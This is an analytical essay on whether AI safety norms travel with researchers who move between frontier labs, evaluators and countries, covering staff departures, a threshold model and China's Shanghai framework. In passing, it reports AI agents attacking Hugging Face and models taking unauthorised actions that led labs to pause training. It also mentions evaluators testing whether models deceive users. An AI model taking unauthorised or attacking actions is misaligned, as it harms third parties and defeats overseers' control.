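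By December 2025, xAI's framework contained six of the nine elements that METR looked for. It lacked conditions for halting development, a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities and a schedule for testing. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine. The opening of xAI's framework also commits the company to very little, since it outlines procedures that xAI "may utilize". A few months later, Olson counted only two or three safety staff at the company.

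The timing weakens xAI as a counterexample. Its founders left their previous employers before any lab had published a frontier safety framework, so they could not have brought experience of working under one. Most were known for building models, not for testing them for dangerous abilities. xAI's shortage of safety staff suggests that it later recruited few people who had worked under such a framework.

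The case shows that recruits from labs that care about safety don't automatically bring a safety culture. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and had warned about the dangers of AI for years. Whatever xAI's recruits thought about testing, the company's leadership assigned few people to it. The first of the five links probably failed for most recruits, and those who did carry the practice would have had trouble with the third, the standing to introduce it. The evidence that hiring from rivals failed to spread safety practices to xAI is suggestive.

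Meta is harder to judge because it published its safety framework in February 2025, several months before it recruited heavily from OpenAI and other labs. Those recruits could not have introduced the framework, but Meta is also not an example of a lab that hired from its competitors and then declined to adopt one. METR found all nine elements it looked for in Meta's framework.

By December 2025, at least 15 people had moved directly from OpenAI to Meta, but Meta's framework had not added a category that OpenAI's includes, the risk that AI systems will speed up their own improvement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar categories. In METR's comparison that month, Meta's framework still covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

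Half a year is a short time to change a large company's policy, and Meta had hired these people mainly to build better models. Several of them did not stay long. Axios points out that frequent departures disrupt the trust and institutional knowledge that research depends on. A recruit who leaves within a year has little time to persuade colleagues to add a new category of risk, and even less to make sure they keep testing for it. This evidence cannot show whether the recruits influenced Meta's safety practices. A better test would compare later versions of Meta's framework with those of the labs its longer-serving recruits came from, and check whether any new tests first appeared in the teams those recruits had joined.

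## What happens when safety staff leave a lab?

When Ruth left a large lab for a smaller competitor, the large lab lost a tester who had learned to distrust a low first score. If several of her old colleagues share that habit, the lab can probably replace her within a few months. If none of them do, the lab may stop repeating its tests at about the time her new employer starts repeating its own. Singh and Agrawal counted what a company gained by hiring an inventor, but a full account would also include what the old employer lost.

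The best-known departures are from OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of the people who left publicly explained why. Their statements are good evidence of why they left but weaker evidence of why others did, since someone who leaves for better pay has little reason to write an open letter about it.

### Departures from OpenAI

In May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned. Leike explained that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reported that OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of its computing power in 2023 but gave it only 1% or 2%.

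More safety staff left OpenAI that summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and described "people sort of individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks.

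A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The company had dissolved the Superalignment team, but some of the remaining staff moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI and the staff who left also disagreed about what safety requires. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders had come to believe that releasing AI early and widely was the safest approach, because people could get used to the technology and find its flaws quickly. Someone who believes this won't think a fast launch sacrifices safety, so a recruit who is used to delaying releases may find that colleagues at such a company oppose delay on safety grounds.

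Some staff left on good terms. Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, left later in 2024 and wrote that he would have more impact in the non-profit sector, where he could publish more freely. OpenAI offered to support his non-profit work.

The next prominent departure came in July 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. The stated purpose was to integrate the two groups, according to Sina's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026). The timing doesn't show that Heidecke left because of the merger.

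The merger could help or hinder safety work. Testers who work beside the people building a model can find problems earlier and teach their methods to more colleagues, but they may find it harder to oppose a launch if their manager is responsible for the research behind it. Stan notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead once before in the previous two years, so even the staff who stayed have had to adapt to changes in management.

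David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of its failures were growing. He called his former colleagues smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices, but thought the pace of launches left them too little room for care.

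In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These are mostly methods, whereas Robinson's main complaint was about culture. He wanted labs to copy the layers of backup and slow planning of nuclear power plants, and wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". He was proposing that labs import know-how from another industry, much as American nuclear operators did when former naval officers led INPO.

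In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This came after more than two years of prominent departures, so it counts against the idea that they destroyed OpenAI's safety practices. It doesn't refute Robinson's criticism, because a company can stop one bad launch and still be too careless in preparing others.

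### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic loses few people, but some have issued public warnings as they left. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in February 2026 when senior staff resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, was one of them and published a two-page letter.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September attracted far more attention. He was not on a safety team. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and reports that he was leaving the industry. He had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, where he stayed only four months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

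Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as responsible. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

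Anthropic had not officially responded when The Next Web covered the resignation, but two senior employees replied under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed that staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both stayed at Anthropic and agreed with much of what Coxon had said about the danger, but disagreed with Coxon about what an employee should do about it.

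Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but he attributed this partly to luck.

Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson mainly criticised their own employer's priorities, while Coxon and Benton put more weight on the race between companies. If Coxon and Benton are right, a lab could recruit many people with strong safety norms, and those norms could still give way under pressure from competitors. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

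### Does safety skill collect outside OpenAI?

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) map about 60 named people, most of them leaders, and their links to around 40 organisations. They conclude that people interested in safety research tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or come back. They think this concentrates safety research outside OpenAI, the largest lab, so that discoveries made elsewhere will have little direct effect on its models.

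The well-known departures up to 2024 fit the claim. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike later joined them. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder known for his work on training models with human feedback, though he stayed only briefly. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, went to Thinking Machines Lab.

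Later moves fit this pattern less well. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, and all three returned in January 2026. Fletcher and Khan describe the start-up's founding group as knowing first-hand how OpenAI aligned and fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of its main models. Some of this knowledge presumably returned with the three, so it is hard to count their departure as a loss of safety skill but their return as purely commercial. A month later, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to lead OpenAI's preparedness work, and Weng was reportedly returning to OpenAI too.

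A map of leaders also can't show where ordinary safety researchers work, and the two available headcounts conflict. The count limited to technical safety research supports the claim, with far more people at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Olson's broader count puts more than half of four labs' safety staff at OpenAI. The claim may therefore hold for research on aligning future systems but not for the staff who test and protect current ones.

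"Concentrates" is also an odd word for some of what Fletcher and Khan describe. They write that the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, dispersed the company's safety-minded leaders among several new organisations. Ten careful people who might be able to set the norms at one lab may be unable to do so anywhere if they join five different companies.

### How a move can help one lab and hurt another

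A simple model shows when a move spreads a norm and when it only weakens the norm at the lab people leave. In the model, two labs have 100 staff each. A norm, such as delaying a release after a bad test, holds in a lab only if at least 25 people there uphold it, meaning they follow it themselves and object when others don't. Ten upholders move from Lab A to Lab B, and ten people who don't uphold the norm move the other way, so both labs stay the same size.

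| Upholders before the move | Upholders after the move | Where the norm held before | Where it holds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in A, 10 in B | 20 in A, 20 in B | A | Neither |
| 20 in A, 20 in B | 10 in A, 30 in B | Neither | B |
| 40 in A, 15 in B | 30 in A, 25 in B | A | Both |

Moving the same ten people destroys the norm in the first case, creates it in the second and spreads it in the third. "Diffusion" usually refers only to the third case, which works because Lab A had more upholders than it needed. The two labs need 50 upholders between them for the norm to hold in both. The first two cases have only 40, so moving people between the labs could not make the norm hold in both.

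Teaching can increase the total number of upholders. If each of the ten movers in the first case persuades one new colleague, Lab B ends up with 30 upholders, and the norm has moved there instead of disappearing. Lab A can recover too, if its remaining 20 upholders persuade five of the newcomers. The patent studies suggest that such teaching is slow, since recruits remained the main users of their own ideas for years.

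If the model is right, a lab could also misjudge the effect of losing staff. In the first case, the norm survives when five upholders leave and 25 remain, but it ends when a sixth leaves. A manager who saw no change after the first five departures might reasonably, but wrongly, expect none after the next five.

Growth can weaken a norm even if nobody leaves. If a lab of 100 people with 30 upholders grew by 97% in a year, Zeki's figure for OpenAI, it would have 197 people, and the share of upholders would fall from 30% to 15% unless some recruits also upheld the norm. To meet the same 25% threshold, the lab would need 50 upholders, so at least 20 of the 97 recruits would have to uphold the norm too.

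The 25% threshold resembles a result from an experiment on social conventions. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) had online groups play a game in which players met in pairs and earned money if they chose the same name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the experimenters joined and insisted on a different one. They consistently overturned the convention when they made up about a quarter of the group or more, but smaller minorities failed.

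The experiment supports the second row of the table better than the first. It tested whether a committed minority could replace an established convention, which is similar to what ten recruits attempt at a new lab. It did not test whether a convention collapses when its first supporters leave. A norm that everyone already follows might survive their departure, because newcomers would conform to it, as the players did before the minority grew large enough to change the convention.

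The threshold may also be higher in a lab. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, but people in a lab have reason to resist delaying a release, which costs money and may cost somebody a bonus. The experimenters' helpers never gave in to the majority, while real recruits often do. Centola and colleagues expected the threshold to vary between settings, so 25% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate for AI companies.

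The group that the percentage refers to also matters. By Olson's count, safety staff made up 3.4% of the employees at four labs, so they could not reach a quarter of any large lab's staff alone. They would need support from people who build models, and a researcher like Coxon may influence a company's norms more than his job title suggests. In a small group, however, one person can be decisive. If two of the eight people who decide on releases will insist on a delay, they make up exactly a quarter of the group, and if one of them resigns, the share falls to an eighth.

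### Moves to evaluators and governments

Some people who leave a lab don't join another one. Benton went to METR, which contributed to the first frameworks largely through former OpenAI staff. Geoffrey Irving, who had also worked at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The News International reports that he has since left that post. Paul Christiano joined the equivalent American institute in 2024. The two-lab model includes only the loss to the lab these people left, and leaves out what they can do from outside.

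An evaluator can work with several companies at once. The British institute has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, as has Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether models deceive their users. A tester who leaves a lab for such an organisation may still pass some skill back to her old lab through her reports.

Her authority is weaker, though. In 2025 Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published the advice, trained the model further and released a later version. The advice may well have helped, but a company that disagreed could have ignored it.

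Suppose a safety researcher can choose between a job at one lab and a job at an evaluator that works with five, and each lab is about to release a dangerous model. At the lab, she has a 20% chance of getting the release delayed, so she can expect to delay 0.2 releases. At the evaluator, she has a 5% chance with each of the five labs, so she can expect to delay 0.25, which makes the evaluator slightly better. If her chance at the evaluator were 3% per lab, the expected number would be 0.15, and she would do more good at the lab. The choice depends on how much influence she loses over each lab, compared with how many more labs she can reach.

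Benton proposes changes that would give evaluators more influence. He wants companies to disclose more about how quickly their models are improving, to report incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and to let outsiders verify that their safety frameworks meet minimum standards. Without these changes, he argues, a company could lose control of its systems and the public might never know. He joined METR partly to show that independent checks are possible, which would matter even if his first few reports changed no decisions.

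Evaluators get much of their skill from people who have recently worked in a lab, and those people's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left in 2024 knows how her employer drew out a model's full abilities then, but may not know the confidential methods it has developed since. Evaluators therefore depend on a steady supply of people from the labs they examine, as well as on access to the models.

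### Should safety staff stay or leave?

In October 2026 deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had already asked lab researchers to consider whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

Joe Carlsmith had made the opposite move a year earlier. At Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI, and he wrote at length about how AI systems might seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that his new job would be to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Outsiders can criticise the constitution, but he could do this work only from inside Anthropic, whose staff write the document and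 train the model on it.

Working inside a lab can also change a person's views. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and staff incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company, so employees tend to conclude that their own company should win the race. Dimmock and colleagues found something similar among financial advisors, whose conduct moved towards that of their new colleagues. Coxon pointed out that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic after giving up his shares. An employee with valuable shares may be just as honest, but has more reason to hope that the company's approach is right.

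Employees may also speak less freely. Carlsmith shared his post with communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, although he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. But Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with some very damaging criticism while still working at Anthropic.

A common argument for staying is that somebody less conscientious would take the job. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel caught between this worry and the fear that by staying they may take part in enormous harm. The argument's strength depends on who would be hired. If the next applicant cares about safety as much as the person who leaves, the lab loses experience but not a supporter of its safety norms. The more an appeal like Bengio's succeeds, the fewer careful people would apply, and the more likely the lab would be to permanently lose a supporter of those norms with each further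 resignation.

The effect of one resignation also depends on how many people at the lab uphold the norm. If 40 do, the norm survives the loss of any one of them. If only ten do, it doesn't hold even when they all stay, and one of them might do more good elsewhere. A single departure determines whether the norm survives only when the lab is near the threshold, and no employee can tell how close her own lab is.

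If everyone who prioritised safety left at once, the safety norm would end in every lab. Such an exit could still be worthwhile if it slowed the companies down or led governments to act. Safety staff are too few to slow development much by leaving, and their absence would mainly reduce testing. Resignations by large numbers of the people who train the models would slow development more, because the companies need them to make progress.

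Staff can also act together without leaving. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is more than three times the number of full-time safety workers Olson counted at four labs, so many signatories probably did other work. OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to staff concern, but the incidents themselves gave both companies a strong reason to stop.

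## Do safety practices cross borders with researchers?

A researcher who moves from a lab in San Francisco to one in Beijing changes both employer and government, so a safety practice that her old colleagues took for granted may become compulsory or irrelevant. Research on migration covers the spread of technology in some depth, but the spread of norms only thinly. None of it is about AI safety, but it suggests what to look for.

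### Technology that followed migrants home

*Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (Kerr, 2008) examines whether immigrant scientists and entrepreneurs in the United States pass technology back to their home countries. Kerr estimated the ethnic backgrounds of inventors on US patents from their names and found that citations between countries tended to follow ethnic ties. Manufacturing output also rose in countries that became more closely connected to American research through these ties, and a 10% stronger connection was associated with 1% to 3% more output.

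Industrial growth in a country might lead more of its engineers to emigrate, rather than result from their emigration. Kerr tested for this using changes in US immigration quotas, which altered how many people could come for reasons largely unrelated to industry in their home countries. The quotas help establish the direction of cause, but not how the knowledge travelled. Surnames on patents don't show whether an engineer emigrated recently or descends from earlier emigrants, and higher output doesn't show whether the knowledge arrived by telephone, through a business deal or with a returning emigrant. The effects were strongest in high-tech industries and among Chinese economies, so the study is more relevant to AI than its age suggests.

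Saxenian (2001) looked at engineers in case studies of Taiwan, India and China. One engineer, Miin Wu, earned a doctorate at Stanford in 1976, saw no use for it in Taiwan and spent more than a decade at American chip companies. In 1989 he founded the chip maker Macronix in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, bringing 30 senior engineers, mostly former classmates and friends, from Silicon Valley. By 1999, US-educated engineers had started 110 of the park's 284 companies. Other engineers, whom the Taiwanese called "astronauts", flew between Taiwan and Silicon Valley once or twice a month. Saxenian (2002), in *Brain Circulation*, argued that both countries gained from this movement, whereas the older idea of a "brain drain" assumed that one country's gain was the other's loss.

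Case studies of a success can't show what would have happened without the returnees. Taiwan's government had already acquired chip-making technology from the United States through a public research institute. It also recruited engineers by offering tax incentives, good housing (which was scarce) and a Chinese-American school on the park's grounds. Only a handful came each year in the park's first eight years, but hundreds a year came once the economy had improved. The returnees therefore sped up growth that had partly attracted them. Know-how also reached India, even though Saxenian found little evidence of people going home to found firms there. Senior Indian engineers at large American companies sent software work to India and helped its suppliers build a reputation.

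*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou on how returnees affect their colleagues' research. When a local scientist began working with a returnee, the quality of the local scientist's research, judged by citations, rose by about 8% in that year and 15% three years later. One additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17% among local scientists who had never worked with any returnee.

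The second result makes the first harder to interpret, because people who had no joint work with a returnee gained about as much as those who did. Perhaps returnees raise the standard of a whole department by what they say in seminars and whom they hire. But a university that can attract a star from the United States is probably also buying equipment and recruiting well in other ways, and its scientists would have improved anyway. Citations may also rise because a returnee's foreign friends start to notice a department's papers, which benefits the department but doesn't mean its research has improved.

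### Foreign study and democracy

Chip makers wanted Miin Wu's knowledge because they could sell what they made with it. Norms are a harder test of whether people carry what they learn across borders, and the best evidence on them concerns students and democracy. *Democracy and Foreign Education* (Spilimbergo, 2009) found that people educated abroad promote democracy in their home countries, but only if they studied in democratic countries.

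*Foreign Students and Democracy* (Spilimbergo, 2006), an earlier draft, explains the method most clearly. It used United Nations records of student flows from 1950 onwards to calculate, for each country, the average democracy score of the places where its students went. A country with 800 students in full democracies and 200 in full dictatorships would score 0.8. The draft then compared this average with the home country's score five years later, adjusting for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

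The estimated effects are modest over five years. If 100 of those 200 students had gone to democracies instead, the average would rise to 0.9. In one of the draft's main estimates, the home country would then score about 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 after five years. The effect would grow over time because a country that is more democratic in one period tends to stay so in the next.

Spilimbergo could not rule out causes that change over time within a country. A government growing friendlier to the West might send more students there and also relax its rule at home, even if the students had no influence. In the draft, Spilimbergo did check whether students choose destinations in anticipation of change at home. On two of three democracy indices, a country's earlier level of democracy did not predict where its students later went.

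The number of students abroad mattered only in some estimates, and an extra term that let the effect of democratic hosts grow with the number of students generally added nothing. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that students carry democracy home, because the effect should then be larger for countries that send more of them. Spilimbergo suggests that the effect comes from a small elite, such as future ministers and heads of government. This would fit the evidence on college presidents and founders, who could act on what they brought. The draft doesn't settle the mechanism. Foreign-trained experts might spread ideas, or they might be so scarce that a dictator has to offer reforms before they will serve. Students also don't always adopt the host country's norms. Pol Pot, who later led Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, studied in France.

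For AI, the most useful part of this research is its focus on the host organisation. We can infer little about a researcher's safety habits from her time in the United States unless we also know which organisation she worked for and what people there did.

### How many AI researchers cross borders

The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, was for years the standard source on the movement of AI researchers. For the first edition, MacroPolo traced the careers of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. About 29% had taken their first degree in China, more than in any other country, but 59% worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. In the 2022 edition, nearly half had taken their first degree in China. The share working at American institutions had fallen to 42%, and the share at Chinese ones had risen to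 28%.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the 2019 sample for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The sample included 100 authors who had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the underlying rate of return could plausibly be anything from about 5% to 18%. The study also classifies employers by headquarters location, so someone at an American company's Beijing laboratory could count as having stayed.

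The Economist found more movement. Among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The findings are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group over time, while The Economist compared different groups of authors. Researchers who had settled in the United States by 2019 mostly stayed, while those who finished their degrees later have been more likely to leave.

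Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. For every 100 who came in 2017, 11 came in the latest year, down from about 55 the year before, so almost half of the fall happened in a single year. Such an abrupt change may partly reflect slow updating of records, but funding cuts and uncertainty over visas make a real decline plausible. Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

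The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much frontier work can now happen without researchers moving to the US or back. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions and 80 had been affiliated with an American one. Most of those 80 are now in China. The first version of the study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the US.

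A year can be long enough to learn a method, since the Glasgow physicists learned a good deal from a few days with their Russian colleagues, but it is short for absorbing a laboratory's culture. An affiliation on a paper also doesn't show whether someone was a doctoral student in computer vision or tested models for dangerous abilities. If a tenth of the 80 had done safety work, eight people in a group of 356, about 2%, could have brought safety practices with them, and the true number may well be lower.

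### Researchers who returned to China

Returnees are few but often senior. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. The next table lists five researchers who took important posts in Chinese AI and shows whether each could have worked under a frontier safety framework beforehand.

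| Researcher | Earlier employer or university | Post in China | Earlier experience of a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google | ByteDance, research leader | Possible |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, chief AI scientist | Possible |
| Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon University | Moonshot AI, founder | No |
| Song-Chun Zhu | University of California, Los Angeles | University posts | No |
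| Wang Zhongyuan | Microsoft Research Asia and Facebook | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, head | No |

Zhu, Yang and Wang either left too early to have worked under a safety framework or worked at a university, where none applied. International Intrigue's *IS China winning the AI talent race?* dates Zhu's move to 2020, three years before Anthropic published the first such framework. Yang finished his doctorate in 2019 and founded Moonshot in 2023. Wang had left Facebook years before he took over the state-controlled Beijing academy (The Washington Times, 2025). He also worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where he could learn an American company's habits without leaving China.

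Wu and Yao are the best test of whether safety practices cross borders with researchers, because both left labs with safety frameworks and had enough authority to introduce a practice at their new employers. Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* reports that Wu had spent 17 years at Google, where he was a vice president and a key researcher on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind's framework had been in force for some months when he left in early 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports Yao's move from OpenAI, which had its own framework throughout his time there.

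But they are best known for building models and AI agents, which is why their new employers wanted them. A vice president for Gemini would have known that the company ran safety tests and what happened when a result was bad, but knowing this is different from having run the tests, as Ruth had. Wu may have been able to describe a careful release process to ByteDance but still have needed someone else to carry it out.

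There is little sign that either move led to a published framework. METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025, and none was from a Chinese company, although the list included South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The absence of a public document doesn't show that ByteDance or Tencent tests its models less carefully than before, and Yao had only just arrived. Neither case can be decided yet. A dated record of each company's tests before and after the appointments would be much better evidence than whether it has a published policy.

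Chinese interest in safety has often arisen without such a returnee. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the 16 that made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Beijing academy published principles for responsible AI in 2019, well before Wang ran it.

### The Shanghai framework

China's closest equivalent to the Western policies is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. It divides risk management into six stages, from identifying risks to governing them. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning that it may be approaching a dangerous ability, needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If it crosses a "red line", a level of risk that nobody should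 accept, developers should suspend development, deployment or both.

This is very close to the limits, early warnings and planned responses that ARC Evals proposed in 2023. The risks also overlap. The laboratory's accompanying tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception and self-replication, among others. OpenAI's first framework had also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, three months before the Shanghai framework appeared. The Shanghai framework may draw on OpenAI's first one, or it may simply reflect more concern about manipulation than OpenAI had.

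The frameworks differ in whom they bind. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are promises by companies about their own models, while the Shanghai framework offers guidelines for developers in general and was written by two organisations that can't delay a launch at Alibaba or ByteDance. In the terms used for Ruth's test, the method transferred largely intact, but the norm transferred only as advice.

Neither organisation's leader could have learned the approach by working under a Western framework before returning home. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, spent many years at IBM in the United States but left in 2017. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, has been a policy affiliate of GovAI, a British research organisation rather than an AI lab, which would have put him in touch with people who study these policies. Other contributors may have had more direct experience. But every Western framework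 was public by then, and nothing in the structure of the Chinese one required inside knowledge, so reading and personal contact explain the resemblance better than migration does. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because similar contents don't establish who read what.

The laboratory also used the framework to test the leading models of the time. The first round placed them in the green and yellow zones, with none over a red line. Those tests may not have drawn out everything the models could do, and the skill of doing so is the part of testing that written documents explain worst. If Chinese testers have learned that skill from people with experience at Western labs, the framework would not show it.

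### The same methods under different rules

Chinese companies have their own legal reasons to attack their models before release. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that requires companies offering generative AI services to the public to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. They must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first group on the list concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state.

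Red teaming in China would be familiar to an American red teamer, but it uses a different definition of harm. If Ruth moved to Shanghai, her employer could immediately use her skill at making chatbots fail, and the law would require her colleagues to continue the practice. Her test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would have less outside support. It might continue alongside the compulsory tests, or lose staff and computing power to them.

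Open release changes other practices. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, as Alibaba does for many of its Qwen models, so anyone can download and run them. Much of an engineer's experience limiting access to weights at Google or Anthropic would no longer apply after release. Testing before release becomes more important, because the company can't withdraw a model later or watch for customers who misuse it on their own computers.

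Developers' safety choices can also affect people in other countries through their models, even when no researcher moves. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen, so careless testing in China could affect customers in the United States.

### Papers with authors in both countries

Co-authorship is one way to observe contact between researchers who don't move. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that American and Chinese AI researchers continue to collaborate despite increasingly hostile language from both governments. This finding is about AI research in general, and collaboration on, for example, a faster image classifier is little evidence about safety.

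The best-known joint work on safety is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in Canada, Stuart Russell in California, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan in Beijing. It called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Two months earlier, Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang were among those who signed a statement from a meeting in Beijing. The statement proposed red lines for AI, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

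A move can create connections between countries long before there are any safety practices to share. Yao and Zhang both had long American careers. Yao, a computer scientist, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhang was a senior executive at Microsoft for many years. They brought home English, reputations and acquaintances, but couldn't have brought the safety practices of labs that didn't yet exist. Twenty years later, their language skills, reputations and contacts made it easier to discuss a new danger with people abroad. Corredoira and Rosenkopf found a similar pattern among chip companies, which started to learn from firms that their former engineers had joined.

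Joint authorship has limits as a measure. Signing a statement is much easier than delaying a product, and most of these authors were professors who had no product to delay. A paper can also list five authors when only two of them exchanged drafts. Papers that report experiments are better evidence, especially if a method used in one author's laboratory later appears in a co-author's. It would be useful to check whether safety papers' share of all AI papers with authors in both countries has risen or fallen since 2018, when relations between the two governments worsened.

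Peer reviewers can also influence what a lab discloses about safety, without working there or co-authoring its paper. When DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared in Nature in September 2025, the company had added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. The review took place after R1's release, so it couldn't affect the decision to release the model.

### Britain and the American labs

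A researcher can join a foreign lab without leaving London. DeepMind began there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic opened London offices in 2023.

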